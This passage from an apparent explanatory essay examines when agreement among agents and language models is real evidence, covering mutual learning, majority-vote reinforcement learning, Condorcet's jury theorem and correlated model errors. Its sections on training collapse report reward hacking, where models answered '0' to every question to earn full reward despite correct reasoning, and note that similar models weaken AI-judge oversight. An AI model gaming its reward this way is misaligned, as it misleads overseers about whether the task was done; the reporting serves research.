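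The two adjustments are equal and opposite, so the sum of the two sets of weights never changes. At a low learning rate, both perceptrons end up near the average of their starting weights. If the starting weights were random, the rule they now share is random too. The perceptrons will classify nearly every new input alike, but their classifications can't be right or wrong, because the task has no correct labels.

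The learning rate also limits how closely they can agree, because each adjustment moves the weights partly sideways as well as toward the partner's. In one version, the weights return to a fixed length of 1 after every step. The angle θ between the two sets then settles where

η/√(2π) = (1 − cos θ)/θ.

At η = 0.1 the angle is about 4.6 degrees, and the perceptrons disagree on about 2.5% of inputs. At η = 1 it is about 49 degrees, and they disagree on 27%. Above η ≈ 1.82 their weights jump to exact opposites, and they disagree on every input. The weights then keep wandering at random but remain exact opposites. *Interacting neural networks and cryptography* (Kinzel and Kanter, 2002) notes that each network's weights therefore fully determine its partner's.

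Kinzel and Kanter also found a use for arbitrary agreement, since a secret key only has to be shared and hard to guess. Two people can train multilayer networks on each other's publicly exchanged outputs until the weights match, then use the weights as the key. In simulations, the networks needed about 400 exchanged bits to synchronise, while an eavesdropper's network that followed the same training rule needed about 50,000 steps on average. Kinzel and Kanter could not rule out faster attacks.

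### A teacher that both once saw

Hara and Yamada (2007), in *Optimization of the Asymptotic Property of Mutual Learning*, gave the pair something to be right about. Two students first learn separately from a teacher, which is a network with fixed weights. They then learn only from each other. These students output the weighted total itself and not just its sign. Each one reduces the difference between its output and its partner's, at its own learning rate η₁ or η₂. If the rates are not too high, both students converge to

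(η₂ × student 1's starting weights + η₁ × student 2's starting weights) / (η₁ + η₂).

The slower learner has the larger influence weight, because it stays near its starting point while its partner moves toward it.

After the teacher is removed, the students get no new information about it, but they can still improve by training on each other. Hara and Yamada measure the similarity between two networks by the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In their example, student 1 has a similarity of 0.6 to the teacher, student 2 has 0.2, and the students have a similarity of −0.2 to each other. Their formula gives starting errors of 0.40 and 0.80. With equal learning rates, both students end at 0.30, below either starting error. If student 2 learns twice as fast as student 1, both end at 0.27, the lowest error possible for any weighted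 average of the two.

The improvement comes from averaging out uncorrelated errors. In this example, the students' deviations from the teacher are exactly uncorrelated. If the students had been more similar, with everything else unchanged, their errors would have been correlated and averaging would have helped less. Once their similarity exceeds 0.2, equal learning rates leave student 1 with a larger error than it started with. At 0.6, both students end with an error of 0.50, and student 1 would do best not to move.

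Finding the best ratio of learning rates requires knowing how close each student is to the teacher. The students cannot work this out from each other's outputs, so someone who can still consult the teacher has to set the rates.

### Labels made by earlier networks

The structure of the data can partly replace a teacher. In *Spontaneous and Collective Learning in a Minimal Agent-Environment Model*, Ariosto, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2026) generate data points in two overlapping clusters. An agent starts with random weights, labels a batch of points +1 or −1, and fits new weights to those labels. It then repeats this with a fresh batch, so each version learns from the previous version's labels. A penalty keeps the weights small.

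If the penalty is too weak, the labels fluctuate and never come to match the clusters. If the penalty is strong enough and the clusters are not too blurred, the agent learns to separate them, often about as well as a classifier trained on the true labels. The first random labels correlate slightly with the clusters by chance. The penalty favours simple rules that divide the data cleanly, so this correlation grows from batch to batch.

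However, the agent cannot learn which label belongs to which cluster, because a solution with the labels swapped is equally likely. If +1 should mean "healthy" and −1 "ill", half of the agents that learn to separate the clusters will call most healthy patients ill. A few examples with known labels would usually reveal the swap. The grouping itself is correct only because the true labels follow the most prominent division in the data. With more than two clusters, some agents settled on stable labelling schemes that used too few labels.

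Ariosto and colleagues then let each agent learn from labels pooled from T other agents. When the clusters overlap heavily, pooling makes learning possible where a lone agent would fail. The limits below give the clusters' spread as a multiple of the distance from a cluster's centre to the midpoint between the clusters. If each batch has as many points as each point has coordinates, a lone agent can learn only when the spread is below about 1.29, even with a very strong penalty. The limit rises to 1.69 when T is 4 and approaches 1.99 as T grows.

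When the clusters are well separated, though, pooling can prevent an agent from learning what it would learn alone. The teachers' labels are random at the start, so they contradict one another, and only a stronger penalty suppresses the conflict.

Pooling also affects how quickly M agents agree on which label goes with which cluster. If each agent learns from one other agent at a time, the time to agreement is proportional to M², because agreement arises by chance, much like Tanaka's memetic drift. With larger pools, the time is only proportional to M. Agents that keep some of their own labels can agree about as quickly, at least when the clusters are hard to tell apart.

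### Two agents with different objectives

The agents in these models had no conflicting goals. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) studies two agents that take turns revising a shared estimate. Agent W moves it toward a target w\*, and agent U moves it toward u\*. Both are small transformers, the type of network used in language models, and have learned to carry out steps of gradient descent on the examples in their prompts. Their parameters stay fixed during the exchange.

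When each step is small, the estimate settles between the two targets. In one dimension, if the agents pull with strengths a and b, it ends at

(a × w\* + b × u\*) / (a + b).

If agent W pulls toward 1 with strength 3 and agent U pulls toward 0 with strength 1, the estimate settles at 0.75, so W misses its target by 0.25 and U by 0.75. In more dimensions, the strengths depend on direction and come from the examples in each prompt. An agent therefore misses its target most in directions where the other agent's pull is much stronger.

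The remaining error grows with the angle θ between the targets. If both targets have length 1 and the agents pull equally hard in every direction, the estimate ends at the midpoint, and each agent misses its target by sin(θ/2). That is 0.26 at 30 degrees, 0.71 at 90 and 1 at 180. Cosentino and colleagues found the same trend in 1,000 simulated exchanges, and their formula predicts the final errors before the agents interact.

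If w\* is what the principal intended, agent U pulls the result away from it, and further turns do not correct the error. The model covers only simple regression tasks, and Cosentino and colleagues call it a stepping stone toward more realistic systems. But the model shows that two competent agents can produce a lasting error simply because their targets differ.

### The majority answer as a reward

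Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. For mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the model's answer matches a known solution. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the known solution with a majority vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each answer used for training earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The group that votes consists of samples from one model, so every training step changes all of its members at once.

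The model trains on the test questions themselves but never sees their answers. This table shows the percentage of answers that were correct before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
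| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Several models surpassed the accuracy of their original majority votes, which might seem to be a ceiling. On AMC, another mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its first majority votes. As the model improves, its majority votes also improve and provide better labels. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well with TTRL as when it trained on the true answers.

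Some of these gains may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right and 22.3% of the hardest. Such a small difference suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting its score. The average length of its responses to the easiest questions was 2,339 tokens (word pieces), close to the limit of 3,072, and fell to 624 after training. The model may have learned partly to finish within the limit and state its answer clearly. Zuo and colleagues emphasise prior knowledge instead, noting that accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest questions but only 17 on the hardest.

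### Right rewards for wrong answers

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially correct on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose 100 answers to a question include the right answer 10 times, one wrong answer 17 times and other wrong answers 73 times. The majority label is wrong, but the 73 other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0, so 73% of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why TTRL works even when the labels are often wrong.

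The 92% figure overstates how reliable the rewards are. In the example, all 17 answers that earn a reward are wrong, and the 10 right ones earn nothing. Training on that question alone makes the popular mistake more likely. The improvement on AIME probably comes mainly from questions where the majority is right, and from skills learned on them that carry over to other questions.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. In a majority vote over 64 samples, the right answer wins only about 5% of the time, so most updates make it less likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward for the model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct. After enough training, someone who asked this question ten times would probably never see the right answer. An early lead grows until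 it becomes permanent, as in the magnet model above its threshold.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of error in the labels. One is sampling variation, which occurs when the winning answer in a limited sample isn't the one the model gives most often overall. The other is *population-majority bias*, where the model's most common answer is wrong. In the two-answer example, more samples would reduce the sampling variation and so make the label wrong nearly every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

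### How collapse shows in the curves

Longer training on larger sets of questions has contradicted Zuo and colleagues' claim that majority voting mitigates *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a similar majority reward, using 32 answers per question, and tested it on questions outside the training set.

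With two of the training sets, MATH and older AIME problems, the model matched the best accuracy of a version trained on the true answers. The third set, DAPO, contained 17,398 generally harder problems. The model kept pace at first on this set, but its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the version with true answers kept improving. At its peak, the model reached about 75% of that version's final performance. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

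During the collapse, three curves change together:

| Curve | What happens |
|---|---|
| Majority reward | Jumps suddenly |
| KL divergence (how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's) | Jumps at the same time |
| Accuracy on other test questions | Falls sharply |

After the collapse, the model produced nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This output earns a high reward because the reward depends only on whether the answers match. A model whose answers match the majority 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6, while a model that answers "0" to every question gets an average reward of 1.

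*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after it had trained on science questions with a majority reward. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution and what the maximum speed of a wheel was, the model reasoned to the correct results, 68.4 grams of sugar and a formula for the speed. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both questions and earned the full reward. The model could still solve the problems, but its final answers no longer depended on its solutions.

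The reward can therefore rise whether a model is learning or collapsing. Without known answers, researchers can still look for signs of collapse by watching for a jump in KL divergence or counting how many different questions receive the same final answer. Neither check will reliably catch a model that has settled on a different wrong answer to each question, because it looks much like a model that answers correctly. Detecting this error requires questions with known answers.

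Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on just the 30 questions of AIME 2024, and its accuracy didn't collapse. On nearly every question, its samples came to agree on a single answer, but that answer differed between questions. They suggest that with so few questions, the samples soon agree, so they all earn the same reward and training stops changing the model. With a large set, training keeps reaching questions on which the samples still disagree, and the model can easily raise its reward by giving the same answer to every question. This may explain why TTRL, which trains on small test sets, showed mostly gains.

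### Delaying or preventing collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked, using known answers to 1% of the DAPO problems (only about 170) to find the peak. This works because accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set. It is the only one of the three remedies that requires outside information.

A second remedy was to take the majority labels from the original model and keep them fixed during training. Training became much more stable, and accuracy about matched the original method's peak. The model can no longer change the labels by changing its answers, so it no longer gains reward by answering 0 to everything. However, training also can't correct any labels that the original majority got wrong.

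The third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. The model then kept improving through three passes and did about as well as a model trained on the whole set with true answers. Shafayat and colleagues picked the easy questions either by the original model's accuracy, which requires known answers, or by the size of the majority among its answers, which does not. Both methods worked, presumably because large majorities were usually right on these problems.

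Newer methods use the votes more cautiously. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when a vote seems unreliable, and their method matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 tests. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when the consensus is strong, and labels some answers as wrong to narrow the search. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding everything except the winning answer, since a less common answer may be right.

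These methods can reduce the damage from weak or unlucky votes. But the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that with such safeguards, the reward still depends on the model's own answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95 times out of 100 will pass almost any test of how strong the consensus is. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check by an outside tool, which can stop a popular wrong answer from becoming the label.

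## Deciding how much agreement counts as evidence

Rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer improved some models and ruined others, and in both cases the answers came to agree. How far agreement should raise confidence depends on where the agents got their answers and how often they make the same mistake.

### Swapping the names of the options

Suppose 20 agents are choosing between A and B. Each agent's next choice depends only on its peers' current choices and on chance, and the agents treat the two options alike, as in the magnet model without bias. When twelve agents start on A and eight on B, the group agrees on A in, say, 90% of runs. If twelve start on B and eight on A instead, the group agrees on B in 90% of runs, because swapping the options' names doesn't change the probability of any step.

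Neither result depends on which option is true. If the group starts evenly split, each option wins half the time, so the consensus is right half the time, however strong the coupling. The group gets no new evidence about the truth while the agents interact, because the rule uses only peers' choices. The rule also has no built-in bias toward the true option, because it treats the options alike. The truth can therefore affect the consensus only through the starting views, and someone who already knows those views learns nothing more about the truth from the consensus.

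Ignoring this can cause a large error. Suppose each of the 20 agents formed its starting view independently, with a 60% chance of being right. Each vote then multiplies the odds on its option by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the 12–8 split gives odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, that A is right. An observer who arrives after the discussion and counts 20 independent votes for A would calculate odds of 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1, when the correct odds are still about 5 to 1.

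Interaction can still make individual agents more accurate. An agent that is right 60% of the time does better by adopting the view of a majority that is right more often, but this only spreads information the group already had.

The argument doesn't fully apply to language models, because they rarely treat options alike. Training biases them toward some options. This bias can reflect knowledge, as when Yang's Claude groups rejected the flat Earth, or error, as when Dhayalkar's Qwen2.5-7B groups came to believe false claims. A biased group's consensus can therefore contain information that its starting views lacked, but it takes separate evidence to establish whether the bias is usually right.

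If two answers are labeled A and B, swapping the labels between runs, as in the measurement of β, also quickly tests the consensus. A group that keeps choosing the same letter after the swap is not responding to the answers at all, while one that keeps choosing the same answer is responding to its content, though it may still be wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

When the starting views carry information, combining them can be very effective. The best-known result is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct regardless of the vote. Each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with group size (counting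 only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large group is close to p, so if p is above one half, the majority is almost surely right. In that case, accuracy also rises with each pair of voters added to an odd-sized group. The pair can change the result only if the majority was ahead by a single vote. They correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a right one if both are wrong. The ratio of corrections to new errors is p to 1 − p. When p is 60%, there are three corrections for every two new errors. When p is 40%, the ratio is reversed, so larger groups do worse.

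With more than two options, voting can pick the right answer even when p is below one half. If 30% of agents give the right answer and the rest scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives this as a reason voting can work in open-ended reasoning, where there are many ways to go wrong.

If accuracy varies between questions, an average above 50% does not guarantee the near-certainty that Condorcet's theorem gives for a large vote. Suppose a language model is given questions with two possible answers, and is right 95% of the time on 40% of them and 45% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 65%. A vote among many samples settles on the model's more common answer to each question. That answer is right on only 40% of the questions, so voting makes the model much less accurate.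 *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* gives the general rule that the accuracy of such a vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

In the example, the samples are independent of each other on any given question, but their errors have a correlation of 0.26 across all the questions because the same questions are hard for all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that voters who never communicate can still make *correlated errors*, mistakes that several of them make together more often than independent voters would. Shared evidence, language and methods can all cause this. Jurors who hear the same convincing liar will tend to be wrong together, even if they vote in secret. Copies of a language model share all their training, and different models are trained on much of the same internet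 text.

One remedy is to apply the theorem separately to each set of circumstances. Jurors may err independently across cases with the same misleading witness, but each juror is probably wrong more often than right in those cases, so the theorem's competence condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. A later version of the theorem requires only that voters' chance of being right exceed 50% by a given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Under this version, larger groups can be more reliable but never become infallible. The model in the example doesn't meet even this weaker requirement, because its chance of being right is below 50% on most questions.

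### When averaging finds the truth

When agents estimate a value on a scale, the corresponding question is whether averaging one another's views brings them close to the true value. Golub and Jackson (2010) answer it for DeGroot's model in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. They assume that each agent starts with the true value plus an independent error, and that these errors have mean zero and do not become negligible for any agent. A growing group then converges to the truth if and only if its largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

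If all the starting errors have variance σ² and the influence weights are π₁ to πₙ, the variance of the final error is

σ² (π₁² + π₂² + … + πₙ²),

which is never more than σ² times the largest weight. If that weight vanishes, so does the error. If one agent keeps a fixed share, a fixed share of its error remains. The sum of squares also shows how many equally weighted independent agents the group is worth, namely 1/(π₁² + … + πₙ²). For the three agents that measured the rod, whose weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, this comes to 2.7.

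A network can waste far more information than that. Suppose a million agents each average their own view equally with the view of one central agent, while the central agent averages everyone's views. The central agent's influence weight is about one third, and it stays above one third no matter how many agents join. The group's agreement then provides only about as much evidence as nine independent agents would.

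Influence can also become concentrated in a small set of agents. Golub and Jackson prove that a group will not converge to the truth, however large it grows, if everyone else always gives some minimum share of attention, directly or through intermediaries, to a set of agents of limited size. A program that shows the same three reports to every agent could easily create such a set. If each agent gives those reports at least 5% of its attention in every round, adding more agents will not average out the errors of the three agents that wrote them.

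How quickly a group agrees doesn't indicate whether it is accurate. Agents who all copy one leader agree after one round, but they also adopt the leader's error. Agents who all give equal weight to every starting view agree just as quickly, and if the group is large, they will be close to the truth.

The assumption that errors average out to zero is as important as the one about influence. If every agent measures the rod with a ruler that reads 2 too low, their estimates will centre on 8, and no choice of weights will bring the average back to 10.

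Language models seem to share errors when they make rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen models on Fermi problems, such as estimating the number of piano tuners in a city. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around that model's average for each question, so averaging them removed the random variation. But the models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 between pairs of models, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Pooling different models reduced this shared error by a factor of at most 1.65, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of at least 2.8.

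### Two learners with separate evidence

Agreement can be strong evidence when two learners look at different things. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced *co-training*, in which each learner sees a different *view* of the same examples. To recognise the web pages of university faculty, for instance, one learner reads the words on a page and the other reads the text of links that point to it. Each learner starts with a rough classifier trained on a few labelled pages. The link learner might find that links reading "my advisor" usually point to faculty pages. It then labels many new pages, and the page learner trains on those labels. The page learner also labels pages for the link learner to train on.

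Blum and Mitchell proved that this can turn a weak starting rule into a very accurate one without more labels, if the two views are independent given the true label. This means that among faculty pages, and likewise among other pages, the wording of a page doesn't help predict the wording of the links. The link learner's mistakes then act as random noise in the page learner's training labels, which the page learner will average out if it can cope with noisy labels.

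Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, showed how to judge accuracy from agreement alone. Their theorem covers any number of labels and learners that sometimes abstain, but the idea is easiest to see with two labels. Among examples with a given true label, let one learner be wrong with probability e₁ and the other with probability e₂. If their errors are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is

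d = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = e₁ + e₂(1 − 2e₁).

If e₁ is at most one half, the last term cannot be negative, so d is at least e₁. Likewise, d is at least e₂ if e₂ is at most one half. Under these conditions, the disagreement rate is an upper limit on each learner's error rate. If the learners disagree on 18% of such examples, each is wrong on at most 18% of them. If they are also equally accurate, the equation gives e = 0.1, so each is wrong on 10%.

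The equation also has the solution e = 0.9, because two learners that are nearly always wrong agree as often as two that are nearly always right. When disagreement is low on both labels, there are four possibilities, which Blum and Mitchell list in a footnote: both learners are right, both have swapped the labels, both call everything positive, or both call everything negative. The last two are easy to notice because one label never appears, and the theorem excludes them. As with the agents that learned to separate two clusters, no amount of unlabelled data can rule out the swap. Dasgupta and colleagues call finding the answer except for which label is which "the best we can hope for" without labels, and suggest using a few labelled examples to determine that.

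This is consistent with the argument about swapping names. The learners' views come from the world, and if those views are independent given the label, only the label can make the learners agree more often than they would by chance. The perceptrons that trained only on each other's outputs had no such label.

The independence condition is hard to meet. Suppose one learner detects a disease from X-rays and another detects it from blood tests. If mild cases are hard to see in both, the learners will miss the same patients, and their disagreement will understate their errors. Dasgupta and colleagues concede that the condition is at best approximately true in practice. Two language models given the same prompt do not come close to meeting it, but a designer can get closer by giving each model different documents or measurements.

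### How dependence weakens unanimity

Suppose five agents all give the same answer to a question with two options. Each agent is right 80% of the time whichever option is true, and the options were equally likely beforehand. One agent's answer has odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, of being correct. If the agents are independent, the odds multiply to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If they are copies that always give the same answer, the other four add no evidence and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

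Most groups fall somewhere in between. The usual measure is the correlation ρ between two agents' errors, which is 0 for independent agents and 1 for copies. If N agents are equally accurate and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (N − 1)ρ) times what it would be if they were independent. They are therefore worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents, the *effective number* of agents. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, and no number of further agents with the same correlation can raise this above 2.

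*Hidden Clones* (2026) applies the formula to families of related models that answer questions about images. A large family whose members err together is worth about one vote, but an ordinary majority vote counts every member. If five of eight voters come from one family, that family can decide every question alone. Giving each family one vote prevents this, but it helps only if the families differ in size and are each usually right.

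The effective number describes how precise an average is. It cannot be put into the odds calculation as if it were a real number of votes, because the odds after a unanimous answer depend on how often *all* the agents are wrong together. The table gives those odds for five agents that are each right 80% of the time:

| How the agents' errors are related | Odds that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|
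| Independent | 1,024 to 1 |
| Correlation 0.1, because difficulty varies smoothly between questions | 116 to 1 |
| Correlation 0.1, because they act as copies on a tenth of the questions | 18 to 1 |
| Copies on every question | 4 to 1 |

In the second row, the agents' chance of being right varies between questions according to a beta distribution. Even a small correlation between agents removes most of the evidence that their agreement provides. Two groups with the same accuracy and the same pairwise correlation can differ sixfold in how much evidence their unanimity provides.

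In the third row, adding agents eventually makes a unanimous answer less convincing. The odds peak at 21 to 1 with four agents, then fall to 9 to 1 with ten and 4.5 to 1 with twenty. Twenty independent agents that are each right 80% of the time would all be right only about 1% of the time, so if all twenty agree, the question is probably one on which they act as copies.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

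Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

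Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract independent people too. But whether shared training or a tempting option caused the overlap hardly matters to someone deciding how far to trust an agreement.

Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. On the HuggingFace questions, each of these similarities raised the rate of matching errors by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

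Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right. The measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them. If they agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option and not just their final choices.

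It is unclear why stronger models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of it. Errors in the answer key might explain some of it. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer counts as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes.

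Shared mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the judge's. Goel and colleagues compared nine judges and found that each gave higher scores to models with errors similar to its own, even after controlling for accuracy. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 67%, although Llama was more accurate by ten percentage points on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

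These results mostly concern models from 2024 or earlier. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among fifteen models, the average correlation between errors was 0.46 on a mixture of mostly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. By the formula for effective number, fifteen models are equivalent to about 2.0 independent ones at the first correlation and 2.4 at the second. Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly, from 0.53 within companies to 0.46 between them on the mixture, and from 0.40 to 0.38 on the harder benchmark. The study of Fermi problems detected no difference between related and unrelated models.

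If the five agents in the earlier table had a correlation of 0.46, the odds that a unanimous answer is correct would be about 12 to 1 when difficulty varies smoothly, and 6 to 1 when the correlation comes from the agents acting as copies of one another on some questions. These odds are only a rough guide, because Chen's questions were not limited to two possible answers and the models were not equally accurate.

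Chen also measured how often every model fails the same question. In a pool of 67 models, all were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Pairwise correlations therefore understated how often the whole pool failed together. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such failures (the 95% interval for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%), and any errors in the answer key would count among them. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models Chen tested failed on 12.7%. Multiple-choice tests may hide such failures because, with dozens of models, at least one is likely to guess the right option.

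When models share errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. By comparison, a majority vote among fifteen independent voters, each right 75% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time on questions with two options.

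Diversity can be worth some loss of accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors are independent, the best group is made up of the most accurate models. This no longer holds when errors are correlated. The preprint gives an example in which a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% answers a question correctly, while a group averaging 81%, mostly GPT models, gets it wrong. One example does not show how often this happens. Chen found that diverse groups beat groups of similar models when their members were equally good, but combining models rarely beat the best single model.

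### Measuring how much to discount agreement

Deciding how much a group's agreement counts as evidence requires test questions that have known answers and resemble the questions the group will actually be asked. The test questions should be new to the models, and someone should check the answer key. For yes-or-no questions, half the correct answers should be "yes", because if most are, agents that accept every claim will seem both accurate and unanimous. Each agent should get the options in random order and answer before it sees any other agent's response.

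The results give each agent's accuracy and the correlation between each pair. If two agents have error rates e₁ and e₂ and are both wrong on a share b of the questions, the correlation is

ρ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

For instance, two agents that are each wrong on 20% of the questions would both be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 12%, the correlation between their errors is 0.08/0.16 = 0.5. Five agents with this correlation between every pair count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent agents. This is a quick way to compare possible groups and notice when a new agent would add almost nothing.

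Counting cases directly is a better way to estimate the odds that a unanimous answer is right. Suppose five agents answer 400 two-way questions and are unanimous on 250, of which 230 are right and 20 are wrong. The odds that a unanimous answer from this group is right are then 230 to 20, or 11.5 to 1. With only 20 errors in the sample, the true odds could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 1 to 19 to 1. The same method works for weaker majorities, such as four against one, and it requires no assumption about how the errors are related.

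Even if all 250 unanimous answers had been correct, they would justify odds of only about 80 to 1 that a unanimous answer is right. When n cases contain no errors, an error rate of up to about 3/n remains plausible at the 95% level, which is 1.2% for 250 cases. It would take about 3,000 unanimous answers with no errors to justify the odds of 1,024 to 1 that independence would imply.

These odds assume that the two options were equally likely beforehand. If a claim had only a 10% chance of being true before the agents answered, its prior odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 11.5 gives about 1.3 to 1, so a unanimous answer raises the chance that the claim is true to 56%, compared with 92% for a claim that started at even odds.

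The same test questions show whether a vote could ever be worthwhile. Chen points out that a method that picks one of the agents' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong. On the mixture of easy benchmarks, the best model was right on 92.3% of the questions and at least one model was right on 96.7%, so choosing among their answers could gain at most 4.4 percentage points. Chen tested four programs that tried to choose the right model for each question on this mixture, and they achieved almost none of that gain. On the harder benchmark, the limit was 12 points.

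If the agents will talk before they answer, the discussion makes their answers more dependent on each other, and the correlations between their separate answers no longer apply to their final answers. The whole group should then answer the test questions together, as it would in actual use, and the count should use its final answers. A new model, a different wording or a harder type of question can change the error rate, so the count should be repeated after any of these changes.

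## Judging whether discussion makes a group more accurate

When agents talk before they answer, one agent's mistake can spread to the rest, but agents can also learn from one another. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether they share only their answers or also the facts and reasons behind them.

### Perfect reasoners who compare estimates

A *Bayesian* agent starts with a probability for each possibility, its *prior*, and revises it by the laws of probability as evidence arrives, which gives its *posterior*. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two such agents have the same prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. *Common knowledge* means that both agents know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

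Aumann's example, adapted here to cards, shows that two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that it is either a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is a 4. The card is a 1, so Ann's estimate is 1/2, while Ben's is 1/3 because he has three possible cards left. Each can work out the other's estimate, but the theorem does not apply because Ben cannot tell whether Ann knows his. He cannot rule out a 3, and if the card were a 3, Ann would think that it might be a 4 and that Ben might be certain.

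Suppose they now speak. Ben says 1/3, and Ann learns nothing new. If the card had been a 3, she would have learned that from his answer and said 0. She says 1/2 instead, so Ben learns that the card is a 1 or a 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

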